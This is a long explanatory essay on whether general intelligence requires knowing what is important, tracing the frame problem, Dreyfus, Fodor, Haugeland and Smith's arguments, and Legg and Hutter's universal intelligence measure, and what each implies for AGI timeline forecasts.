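# Does general intelligence require understanding what is important, and what does the answer imply for AGI timelines?

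## What does it mean to say that intelligence includes knowing what is important?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and a small field of forecasters publishes estimates of when it will arrive. Some philosophers and AI researchers think many of those estimates are too early. They argue that intelligence includes knowing what is important as well as solving problems, and that today's machines do not know what is important.

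People use the word "important" for at least three things in this argument. One is *relevance*, the bearing of a fact or option on a task whose goal is already given. Suppose a manager at a company that washes hospital linen asks a new analyst why one customer's invoices keep coming out wrong. The shared drive holds forty thousand files, and she needs three of them: the contract, the price list and a spreadsheet. She recognizes these as relevant without opening the rest, most of which never cross her mind.

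A month later, the manager lets her decide what to work on for the next quarter. She could automate the invoicing, find out why two hospitals left, or rebuild a forecasting tool that everyone complains about. She is able to do any of these, but she has to decide which one deserves three months, and she may not learn whether she chose well until long afterwards. This decision takes *judgement of worth*, the ability to decide which goals, problems or projects deserve effort. Researchers call it research taste, which covers choosing problems and deciding when to trust a result or drop an approach.

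When the project then succeeds or fails, she cares about the outcome. *Caring* here means that outcomes matter to the system itself, not only to its makers or users.

People often have one of these without the others. An indifferent consultant can choose projects very well, a devoted founder can spend ten years on a product nobody wants, and a clerk who finds any document in a minute may have no idea what the company should do next. The line between relevance and judgement of worth is not sharp. If someone tells the analyst that her goal is profit, choosing a project looks like another question of relevance, this time to a larger goal. A useful test is how much the stated goal leaves her to decide. If she is asked to "fix the invoices", she knows what to look for and when she has finished, but if she is asked to "do something good for the company", she has to decide most of that herself.

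### How current systems learn

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that often has many billions of adjustable values. Developers train it in stages.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. A program feeds the network enormous amounts of human-made text and other data, and the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the values slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Nobody writes rules about which facts matter for which tasks. Any such knowledge the model has developed because it helped with prediction.

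Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In programming, for instance, a model may write many solutions to one problem while a separate program tests each one. Such a reward is *verifiable*, because a machine can compute it by checking the result. Some proofs can be checked by computer in the same way, but a machine can't check whether the analyst spent three months well.

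In addition to building larger systems, developers now make large gains by letting systems use more computing power for intermediate steps before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The improvements are clearest in mathematics, coding and science.

Training on human writing exposes a model to many opinions about what matters, and training on rewards exposes it to numbers that somebody chose to assign to outcomes. How much a model can learn about importance from either is disputed.

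### Which definitions of AGI already include it

Whether AGI needs judgement of worth depends a good deal on whose AGI it is.

Some definitions are based on human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. Judging relevance is part of reasoning, which the paper describes as the flexible control of attention on novel problems. The definition hardly covers judging what is worth doing, because planning means devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, and the tester supplies the goal.

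Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties but go somewhat further. They include "selective attention", the ability to focus on information relevant to current goals, which is almost the definition of relevance. They also include setting goals and generating new hypotheses and experiments. But a system can set goals without setting good ones, and they decline to make creativity a separate faculty, partly because the quality of a creative product is so subjective. They class a system's values and appetite for risk as "propensities", which they want evaluators to measure separately from cognitive ability, and neither list includes caring.

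OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plenty of paid work consists of deciding what to do, so the definition seems to include some judgement of what is worth doing. But it covers only "most" such work, so a system could meet it while people still chose the projects. The wording also leaves room for disagreement about real systems. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was among those who disagreed.

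Forecasters often prefer a third approach and ask when AI will automate AI research. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. The AI systems would then have to choose the experiments themselves, so this definition requires fairly good judgement about which experiments are worth running. Cotra also describes a much lower bar, "adequacy", which AI systems meet if they can make any progress at all without humans. Tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might eventually meet it with very little such judgement.

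Other milestones deliberately exclude the ability to choose which experiments to run. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* has to carry out experiments faster than the best human engineer, but does not have to think of them or rank them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates an Automated Coder, which can replace a project's whole coding staff, from a later Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the top human researcher.

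*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) goes furthest. It defines AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can "prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments". The definition therefore includes judging what is worth doing. Bennett adds that such a system needs motives, and having them may come close to caring. Bennett contrasts this with an older definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, the goals can be anything, and the system need not judge them.

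More data about AI systems will not settle which of these definitions to use. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly commends it, so any definition of intelligence reflects someone's view of which behaviour is worth having. To test the practical effect of the choice of definition, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the family that measures task performance. It failed under three others, and the evidence did not settle it under the economic one.

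### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over years. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, one forecaster gives a 60% chance that an Automated Coder exists by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The remaining 20% covers all later dates and the possibility that one is never built. In these terms, saying "AGI is not near" means moving probability from the early years to later ones, and the claim is more useful if it specifies how much.

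Forecasters commonly draw a line through past progress and extend it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticizes these lines for following what is easy to measure rather than how close AI is to doing AI research. Expert surveys are an alternative, but their results can depend mostly on how the question defines advanced AI. Aguilera Briones cites survey medians of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Cotra similarly says that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median wait.

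### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for longer timelines runs like this:

1. General intelligence requires understanding what is important.
2. Current AI systems lack that understanding.
3. Current methods will not supply it soon.
4. So AGI is not near.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody will find a new method in time. It requires "important" to mean the same thing throughout the argument, and often it does not. For example, showing that language models do not care about anything does not by itself show that they cannot find the right file.

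If "important" means relevant to the task, few people dispute the argument's premise that intelligence includes knowing what is important, since a worker who cannot tell which facts bear on a job cannot do it. People disagree about whether machines have this ability outside familiar situations, and whether any program could. This disagreement goes back to the frame problem, the puzzle of how a reasoner considers only what is relevant without first examining everything that is not.

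If "knowing what is important" means judging what is worth doing, the opening premise is open to dispute, because a system might do nearly all intellectual work while people choose the projects. Researchers can at least partly test the claim that current systems lack this judgement. The claim about methods depends on whether training can teach good choices where no program can check the answer.

If knowing what is important means caring about it, the argument becomes mostly philosophical. Its defenders have to explain why a system that cares about nothing could not be generally intelligent, however well it performed. They also need a reason to think that more training would not make the system care, such as the claim that only a living thing with something to lose can care.

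Definitions alone can settle step 1. If AGI is an artificial scientist that sets its own priorities, then it requires judgement of worth, and no experiment could show otherwise. If intelligence is the ability to satisfy whatever goals one is given, AGI does not require that judgement. But settling the question this way changes only what we call AGI. A machine might write all of a company's software and prove new theorems, but wait for a person to say which software and which theorems. Two forecasters could agree on when this machine will arrive and on everything it will do, yet disagree about whether to call it AGI.

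The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, the claim about methods and time. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models illustrate why. GPT-4, from 2023, scored zero out of ten on novel reasoning, auditory processing and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-5, from 2025, scored seven on reasoning and six on auditory processing, but still zero on memory storage. On this definition, AGI requires all three abilities, and the best systems in 2023 lacked them. Steps 1 and 2 were therefore equally true of each ability, but they didn't show which gaps would narrow within two years. If AGI requires an ability, the probability of AGI by a given date can be no higher than the probability that developers have supplied that ability by then, and only step 3 helps to estimate the second probability.

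### Who presses which version

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that programs following explicit rules could not cope with relevance in everyday situations, and the philosopher John Haugeland held that computers fail to understand because they do not care. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke focuses on "relevance realization", the process by which a limited agent picks out what is relevant in an open-ended world. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, rejects the premise that general intelligence exists, whether artificial or natural, because different abilities suit different problems and can conflict with each other.

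AI researchers disagree, and many of them argue more about methods than about the nature of minds. Bennett grants that making models bigger will work eventually, but thinks this claim holds only because "eventually" sets no time limit, since these models need many examples and novel situations by definition offer few. Defenders of current methods reply that reward, or enough human text, will teach a system what matters.

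Forecasters mostly don't address caring. They do consider judgement of worth in the form of research taste, because they want to estimate how much faster an AI company should progress if its systems choose better experiments. Some are impatient with arguments that AI lacks an essential ability. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes the last ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". The two limitations Kokotajlo finds most plausible are difficulty learning continually after deployment and difficulty learning from little data, neither of which is a failure to know what is important.

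## Why could early AI programs not tell what was relevant?

The analyst at the linen company picked three files out of forty thousand without opening the rest. In the late 1960s, AI researchers began to see how hard that ability is to program, while working on what looked like a much smaller problem. Many of them were building logic-based AI programs, which stored facts about the world as sentences in a formal language and used logic to deduce what would follow from an action. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that such a program has to be able to deduce what each action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes. They called this the frame problem.

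### Telling a program what stays the same

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules:

- Colour(x, c) holds after Paint(x, c). If someone paints an object a certain colour, it then has that colour.
- Position(x, p) holds after Move(x, p). If someone moves an object to a certain place, it is then in that place.

Suppose that object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Any person would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the program can prove only that it is in the garden. Neither rule specifies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, so the program cannot rule out that A changed colour on the way.

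A programmer can fix this by adding *frame axioms*, which state what an action does not affect. This example needs two: moving a thing does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. When McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that one person could telephone another, they similarly had to add the assumption that somebody who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

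The problem is that a program needs so many of these statements. M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and nearly every pair needs a frame axiom, because most actions affect very little. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 pairs. If each action changes five properties, only 500 pairs involve a change, so the programmer has to write 99,500 statements that an action leaves a property unchanged, and each new action can require up to 1,000 more.

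The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) that a blanket rule such as "if anything is blue, it stays blue" fails, because the program must also allow for someone painting a blue thing red. Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, could work through all its frame axioms only because its designers gave it a simple world with very little to keep track of.

Programmers wanted their programs to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Researchers call this assumption the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion, whereas a conclusion reached by default must be withdrawn if new facts contradict it. For example, moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but moving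 it into a pot of paint does, and nobody can list all such exceptions in advance.

Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, roughly assumes that as few abnormal things happen as the known facts allow. At first these logics gave some odd results. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Anyone would expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die. But the facts also fit a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each story contains exactly one change, so assuming as few changes as possible does not rule out either one. Researchers found ways around this and other difficulties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the logical problem as more or less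 solved.

### Ignoring most of what you know

A program with a default rule still has to find the exceptions. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the teapot stays where it was, but any spoon in the cup moves too. Checking every stored fact after every movement would catch the spoon, but it would take far too long for a robot that knew as much as a person. Most logic-based programs used a faster method, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They updated whatever the action directly concerned and left everything else as it was, so they missed indirect changes such as the spoon's movement.

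Dennett illustrated the difficulty with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of implications to a list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

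R2D1 fails because it has to consider an implication before it can label it relevant or irrelevant. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, had noticed the same problem in deductive programs. If you add statements about relevance to such a program, it still derives all the useless conclusions, then derives more about how useless they are. Dennett thought a planner must somehow ignore most of its knowledge without looking through it first.

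More accurate knowledge would not save R1D1 either. Suppose it knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon and a 0.999996 probability that there will be no live elephants in the room. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time to use it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the problem was harder than this, because nobody can say in advance which facts might matter. *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow, 2013) gives an everyday example. The result of tonight's football game, a seemingly unrelated fact, can help you judge whether there is beer in your friend's fridge if your friend's favourite team was playing and your friend drinks too much whenever it wins. So a reasoner cannot safely rule out any part of its knowledge beforehand, and it has no time to search all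 of it. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Fast search does not solve this problem. A search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page, among billions, that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to think of searching for the two together. Fodor's puzzle is how a reasoner comes to think of it.

Fodor concluded that no computational theory could explain general reasoning. He argued that a computation responds only to the form of the symbols it works on, while a belief's relevance depends on how it relates to everything else the thinker believes. Dennett drew the milder conclusion that some mechanism in the brain must supply the relevant knowledge in time, since people make midnight snacks without first proving that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. He therefore regarded the frame problem as a problem about thinking in general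 that AI researchers happened to discover first.

### Rules for applying rules

Hubert Dreyfus thought the problem made the whole approach unworkable. Minsky had proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. He called these descriptions "frames", a separate use of the word. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) objects that a program would first have to recognize that it was at a birthday party. For that it would need another frame listing which features of its surroundings indicate a party, then another specifying when to use that one, and so on without end.

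*Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which a program analyzes a picture. To pick out two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must separate features such as hair from shadows, which requires identifying the scene as one where faces turn up, such as a home. To recognize the home, it must select the people in the picture and not the clouds. At every stage, the program needs a rule for selecting features, but it must identify the context before it can choose the rule.

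Dreyfus thought researchers had avoided this problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings where the programmer decided in advance which few features could matter. They assumed that methods that worked there would also work in everyday life, but Dreyfus found no case where they had.

Dreyfus, following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, argued that people escape the regress because they never start from meaningless facts. According to Heidegger, we hear a motorcycle straight away, without first hearing a noise and working out that a motorcycle made it. Similarly, a carpenter sees a hammer as something used with nails to build things, without first seeing an object of a certain shape and looking up its function. On this view, human needs, interests and bodies organize the world from the start, so no rule has to add relevance to bare facts later.

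Dreyfus also described how this world changes with experience. A city itself looks different to someone who has learned their way around it. When a response to a situation turns out badly, the person learns to notice finer differences between such situations, and the next one calls for a better response.

Dreyfus combines two ideas. One is that people learn through practice to perceive directly what is relevant, which a machine with no needs could also do. The other is that people care about things in the first place because they have needs and interests. If such a machine learned to pick out what was relevant, it would be a counterexample only to the idea that relevance depends on having needs.

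### Whether the circle is vicious

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, replied to an early form of Dreyfus's argument long before the versions above. Dreyfus had written that the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a program that must settle one of them first will go round in a circle. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered with two equations:

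x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Adding the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99 gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could solve them, since x depends on y and y depends on x, but programs deal with this sort of mutual dependence all the time. Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his failure to think of a procedure as evidence that there was none. For instance, Dreyfus wrote as though a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, which would be like reading the whole telephone directory to find one number. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of his day, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

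Papert was right that mutual dependence alone does not make a problem unsolvable for a computer. But the equations are easy to solve because somebody has already written down the two that bear on x and y, and no others. In everyday life, if Fodor is right, any fact could turn out to be relevant, and Papert's example does not show how a program would find the ones that are. Papert did grant that computing with many interdependent quantities raised deep problems, which he expected mathematicians and programmers to work on.

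Papert also asked whether a chess program played badly because it was a computer or because it lacked knowledge. He thought even a mildly intelligent robot might need more knowledge than one programmer could put into it. Nobody could test this in 1968, because nobody had a way to give a program anything close to a person's general knowledge.

### People miss things too

Papert also complained that critics of AI exaggerate what people can do, a mistake he called the "superhuman human fallacy". Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, made a similar complaint about Fodor. Suppose you have invited Granny to dinner. She likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specializes in osso buco, so you make osso buco. You don't recall that she once said good veal was impossible to find now. Your decision was reasonable even though you overlooked something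 relevant. Fodor wanted to know how people manage to consider all the relevant evidence they have, but Sperber and Wilson argue that people always overlook some of it.

They offer an account of what people do instead. The relevance of a piece of information depends on its *cognitive effect*, meaning the beliefs it allows you to form or revise, and on the *processing effort* it takes to get that effect. Other things being equal, information is more relevant the greater its cognitive effect, and less relevant the harder it is to process. Imagine that you have a ticket for a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000, and that someone tells you one of these:

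- (a) You have won $500.
- (b) You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
- (c) Exactly one of these two claims is true: that you didn't win $500, and that 49 is not the square root of 2207.

Statement (a) is more relevant than (b) because it contains all the information in (b) and more. Statement (c) is logically equivalent to (a), but it is less relevant because you have to work out that 49 squared is 2,401 before you can use it.

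A mind that measured the effect and effort of every possible thought would run out of time to act, as R2D1 did. Sperber and Wilson suggest that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. This works much better than chance because evolution and learning have made useful things tend to be easy to notice and remember. For example, people notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and when they see a snake, they recall what they know about snakes.

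Sperber and Wilson answer Hamlet's problem by proposing that several lines of thought are always competing for attention, and that the mind puts more effort into a line that is producing results and drops it when it stops producing them. The mind can do this by responding to rises and falls in the results, as a person walking uphill responds to the slope, without calculating a value for each thought. Such a mind will sometimes give up on a thought just before it would have produced a result. Sperber and Wilson accept this, and remark that an individual's chances of making a scientific discovery really are slim.

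The account works only if useful memories are also the easiest to reach, and Sperber and Wilson say they have no theory of memory of their own. Chow focuses on this gap. A *heuristic*, a shortcut that usually works, can easily limit how much a person considers. For example, someone could decide quickly by basing every decision on the top three items of their grocery list, but the decisions would be bad. The account must also explain why people's shortcuts so often turn up something helpful.

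Chow's explanation is that human memory is highly organized, like a large bookcase arranged by genre and author. A simple method will find *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in such a bookcase, but no method will do nearly as well if the books are in random order. On this view, people rely on heuristics that draw on their organized knowledge, and don't solve the problem of knowing what is truly relevant. They try to solve it only in work such as science and philosophy, where progress is slow. Chow does not claim to know how the brain organizes its knowledge, and regards that as the question worth studying.

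Wheeler had raised a similar doubt about appeals to human limits. A limited mind ignores a great deal, but unless something guides what it ignores, there is no reason to expect those things to be irrelevant.

This reply weakens Fodor's case considerably, because a machine does not have to do what people cannot do either, but it leaves most of the engineering problem unsolved. Samuels (2010), in *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance*, similarly argues that some of the difficulties are worrying only if we make implausible assumptions about how much people can do, while others are hard research questions for any theory of thought. Chow cautions that a program's heuristics may work well because its programmers worked out beforehand what was relevant to the task, and nobody has explained how the programmers did that.

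### Doing without representations

Dreyfus put much of the blame on internal representations, the stored descriptions of the world that a program consults before it acts. If he was right, a machine without them might not face the frame problem. Wheeler agrees with much of Dreyfus's diagnosis, but thinks it is of little use to scientists until someone describes a mechanism.

One candidate is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket looking for a mate. The cricket's ears are built so that the eardrum nearer a sound vibrates more strongly, and she moves towards that side. The nerve cells that connect her ears to her movements respond properly only to the rhythm of her own species' song. Other sounds don't produce the right movements, so she never has to separate relevant sounds from irrelevant ones. The mechanism contains no description of the context and no rule for recognizing it.

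Wheeler points out, however, that a robot with representations can avoid the regress too. Franceschini and colleagues built one that steers around obstacles towards a light. Before each movement, it makes a small temporary map that shows only the directions to avoid, measured from the robot's own position. The map serves a single purpose, so the robot needs no further rule for deciding when the map is relevant. Wheeler concludes that representations do not always create the frame problem.

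Getting rid of them is not enough either, because people can cope with an open-ended range of new contexts and the cricket copes with only one. Wheeler calls the difficulty of acting well in a given situation the *intra-context* frame problem, and the difficulty of adapting to unfamiliar kinds of situation the *inter-context* frame problem. Special-purpose mechanisms such as the cricket's may deal with the first, but Wheeler grants that it remains mysterious how any collection of them could adapt to new contexts. He suggests that networks whose parts continually alter one another's behaviour might do it. His examples had handled only simple tasks, such as homing in on a target, and he calls the evidence far from decisive.

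Dreyfus had the same complaint about Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots, which others had praised as free of the problem. The robots used their sensors to check the world directly, so they had no internal model to keep up to date. But they responded only to a small, fixed set of features, so they never had to work out what to do when different features became relevant.

### What carries over to systems that learn

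Several premises in these arguments apply only to programs with hand-written rules. Frame axioms multiply because a programmer states facts one by one and the program deduces consequences from them. A neural network does not need such a list, because it can learn from its training data that objects usually keep their colour when someone moves them.

Dreyfus's regress also depends on the premise that a program must choose a rule before applying it, and must use another rule to choose. Chow, responding to a similar argument by Fodor, observes that there is no regress if some processes run without being chosen, either because a few features of the situation trigger them or because they are part of the system's basic design. A trained network works this way. It processes the whole picture, and training has already settled how much a patch of hair or a shadow will affect the result. The interpretations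 of the eyes, the face and the room can all influence one another, as x and y do in Papert's equations.

The objection about micro-worlds is also weaker against large language models, but it still partly applies. Developers influence what a model learns to treat as relevant when they choose its data and rewards, but they do not decide what is relevant in each case.

Dennett had already written that AI researchers took a possibly dangerous shortcut by installing knowledge in their programs instead of letting the programs learn it. He thought programs built on typical situations would keep behaving like insects in unusual ones until they could learn from their mistakes without a designer's help.

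Fodor's observation that any fact may turn out to matter is about the world, so it applies to every kind of system, as does the limit on time. Wheeler's inter-context problem also applies to neural networks, because a network will meet situations that its training didn't cover. Some philosophers argue that neural networks face the frame problem too. Wheeler thought that the network researchers of his day had mostly avoided it, as the logic-based researchers had, by working in restricted worlds.

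Researchers can test how far a program's learned ability to pick out what is relevant extends to unfamiliar situations, and some have begun to do so by giving language models puzzles based on the frame problem. The failure of hand-written rules does not establish Vervaeke's claim that no algorithm can realize relevance, so that claim needs a separate argument.

When Dennett published his story about the robots, hand-written rules were the main way people hoped to build general AI. A forecaster who accepted his argument, or Dreyfus's, had good reason to consider early dates for general AI less likely. To draw the same conclusion about systems that learn, a forecaster would need evidence that they misjudge what is relevant in new situations, and a reason to think that broader training will not soon fix this.

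## Could a system be generally intelligent if nothing mattered to it?

Dreyfus traced relevance back to human needs and interests. John Haugeland, who drew on Dreyfus's work, went further in a 1979 essay on language. He wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", and argued that a machine could not properly understand even ordinary stories unless something mattered to it.

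### The rat and the translator

*Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) explains several kinds of context that Haugeland described readers drawing on. A chess move makes sense only in light of the rules and the earlier moves. Understanding the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" takes common sense, since grammar alone does not settle whether the coat or the tub was wet. Following a detective story takes a grasp of the whole situation, because the reader has to guess which details will matter later.

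So far, this concerns only relevance. Haugeland then told a story that he thought also required caring to understand. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, reproduces it. A friend of his kept a white rat that was tame enough to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded.

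Suppose someone has to translate this into German. German has several words for "sheepish", with different suggestions that a person is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that the translator must see that the incident was embarrassing to choose correctly, and that only a being with a sense of itself, which events can awkwardly compromise, can see that.

The second claim is the controversial one. Haugeland thought that readers need to have had feelings like guilt and shame, though they need not have lived through the same events as the characters. In another of his examples, Lucifer explains his expulsion from heaven as if it had been a small social blunder, and we get the joke because we have felt guilt and shame on a smaller scale. Haugeland also thought that understanding everyday conversation constantly requires such feelings, so engineers could not build a machine for plain English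 first and leave literature until later.

Haugeland made a similar claim about science in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis. Scientists put their theories at risk by making claims that an experiment could contradict. Taking that risk achieves nothing unless someone cares when theory and observation conflict and works to resolve the conflict. If it persists long enough, the responsible thing may be to give up the whole theory, along with the methods and career built on it. Haugeland was confident that computational machines could not take responsibility in this way. He distinguished this from the problem of relevance, such as working out that a box "in the pen" is probably in a playpen and not a fountain pen.

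### Smith's argument

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed a related argument in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith distinguished *reckoning*, the calculating power that computers already have, from *judgment*, which is fair-minded deliberation suited to the situation and grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith's "judgment" therefore covers much more than judgement of worth, and it includes caring. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the main steps of his case in a tribute, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026). Put in order, they are roughly these:

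1. The world does not come already divided into objects. Dividing it up in a way that supports our projects, which Smith called "registering" it, is something intelligence has to achieve.
2. A genuinely intelligent system must register objects as objects in the world, and not just manipulate its own internal representations.
3. To do so, it must be able to distinguish appearance from reality, so that there is such a thing as its getting an object right or wrong.
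4. That difference must matter to the system itself.
5. Nothing matters to the computers we build. They represent the world in ways that matter only to us.
6. So those computers are not genuinely intelligent.

Smith added that the system must see itself as a knower. He predicted that neither deep learning nor any other approach proposed at the time would produce genuine intelligence.

Step 4 is the part of the argument most open to question. A stock-keeping program's database lists 400 clean sheets in a hospital's linen store, for example, but a camera counts 300 on the shelf. Someone who thinks of the sheets as real things knows that the right number is however many are on the shelf, so the database is wrong. An engineer can write the program to correct the database to match the camera's count, which gives it at least a simple version of step 3. Smith would presumably reply that the program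 has only two numbers and an instruction about which one to keep, and that only the engineer cares how many sheets there are. This may well be true, but the database now lists 300 sheets whether or not the program cares. Step 4 needs some further reason to think that a system that doesn't care will get things wrong.

Mitchell offers two considerations that might supply one. The first is that language models never had to register the world for themselves, because they learn from text written by people who had already done so. The second is that AI still cannot reliably deal with what lies outside its training. Mitchell compares this to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. After rooms for carrots and tall things, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

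The first consideration is about where an ability came from. The analyst at the linen company didn't invent the category "invoice" either, but she uses it perfectly well. Borrowed categories would count against a model only if they worked less well than categories a system had formed itself, for instance when the old ones stop fitting. The first consideration therefore depends on the second, which does predict failures and so could affect a timeline. Those failures would show that a system misjudges what is relevant in unfamiliar situations, as Wheeler worried any collection of special-purpose mechanisms would, but not that indifference was the cause. Mitchell describes no experiment linking indifference to such failures, and presents the claim that chatbots have no self with anything at stake as a personal view.

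Mitchell thinks reckoning includes winning gold medals in mathematics competitions, doing complex programming and predicting protein structures. If it does, a system might meet some definitions of AGI without any judgment in Smith's sense.

### A measure that takes the goal as given

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, leaves caring out altogether. They turned it into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

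Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. It can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It takes the same history, including the agent's latest action, and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
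- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra binary digit halves it.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
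- Σ is the instruction to add up the results, and Υ is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

An environment with a 10-digit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-digit description about one in a million. An agent therefore gets a high score by doing well in many simple environments and reasonably well in more complex ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it collects plenty of reward in one fairly complex environment and hardly any elsewhere.

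One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows that an agent's goal comes from its environment. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the player instead kept the coins after a wrong guess, the best strategy would be always to guess zero (or always two), which is wrong three times in four. A good learner will find the best strategy under either rule, but nothing in its intelligence makes one version of the game more worth playing than the other. The environment sends the reward, and whoever specifies the environment decides what earns it.

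Only the final standard of success has to come from outside the agent. The agent can still learn that other things are important as means. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead learns to climb. Reward also determines which features of the environment are relevant, since an agent loses nothing by ignoring those that don't affect its reward.

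Somebody also has to decide how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The formula is useless as a practical test because no program can calculate K in general.

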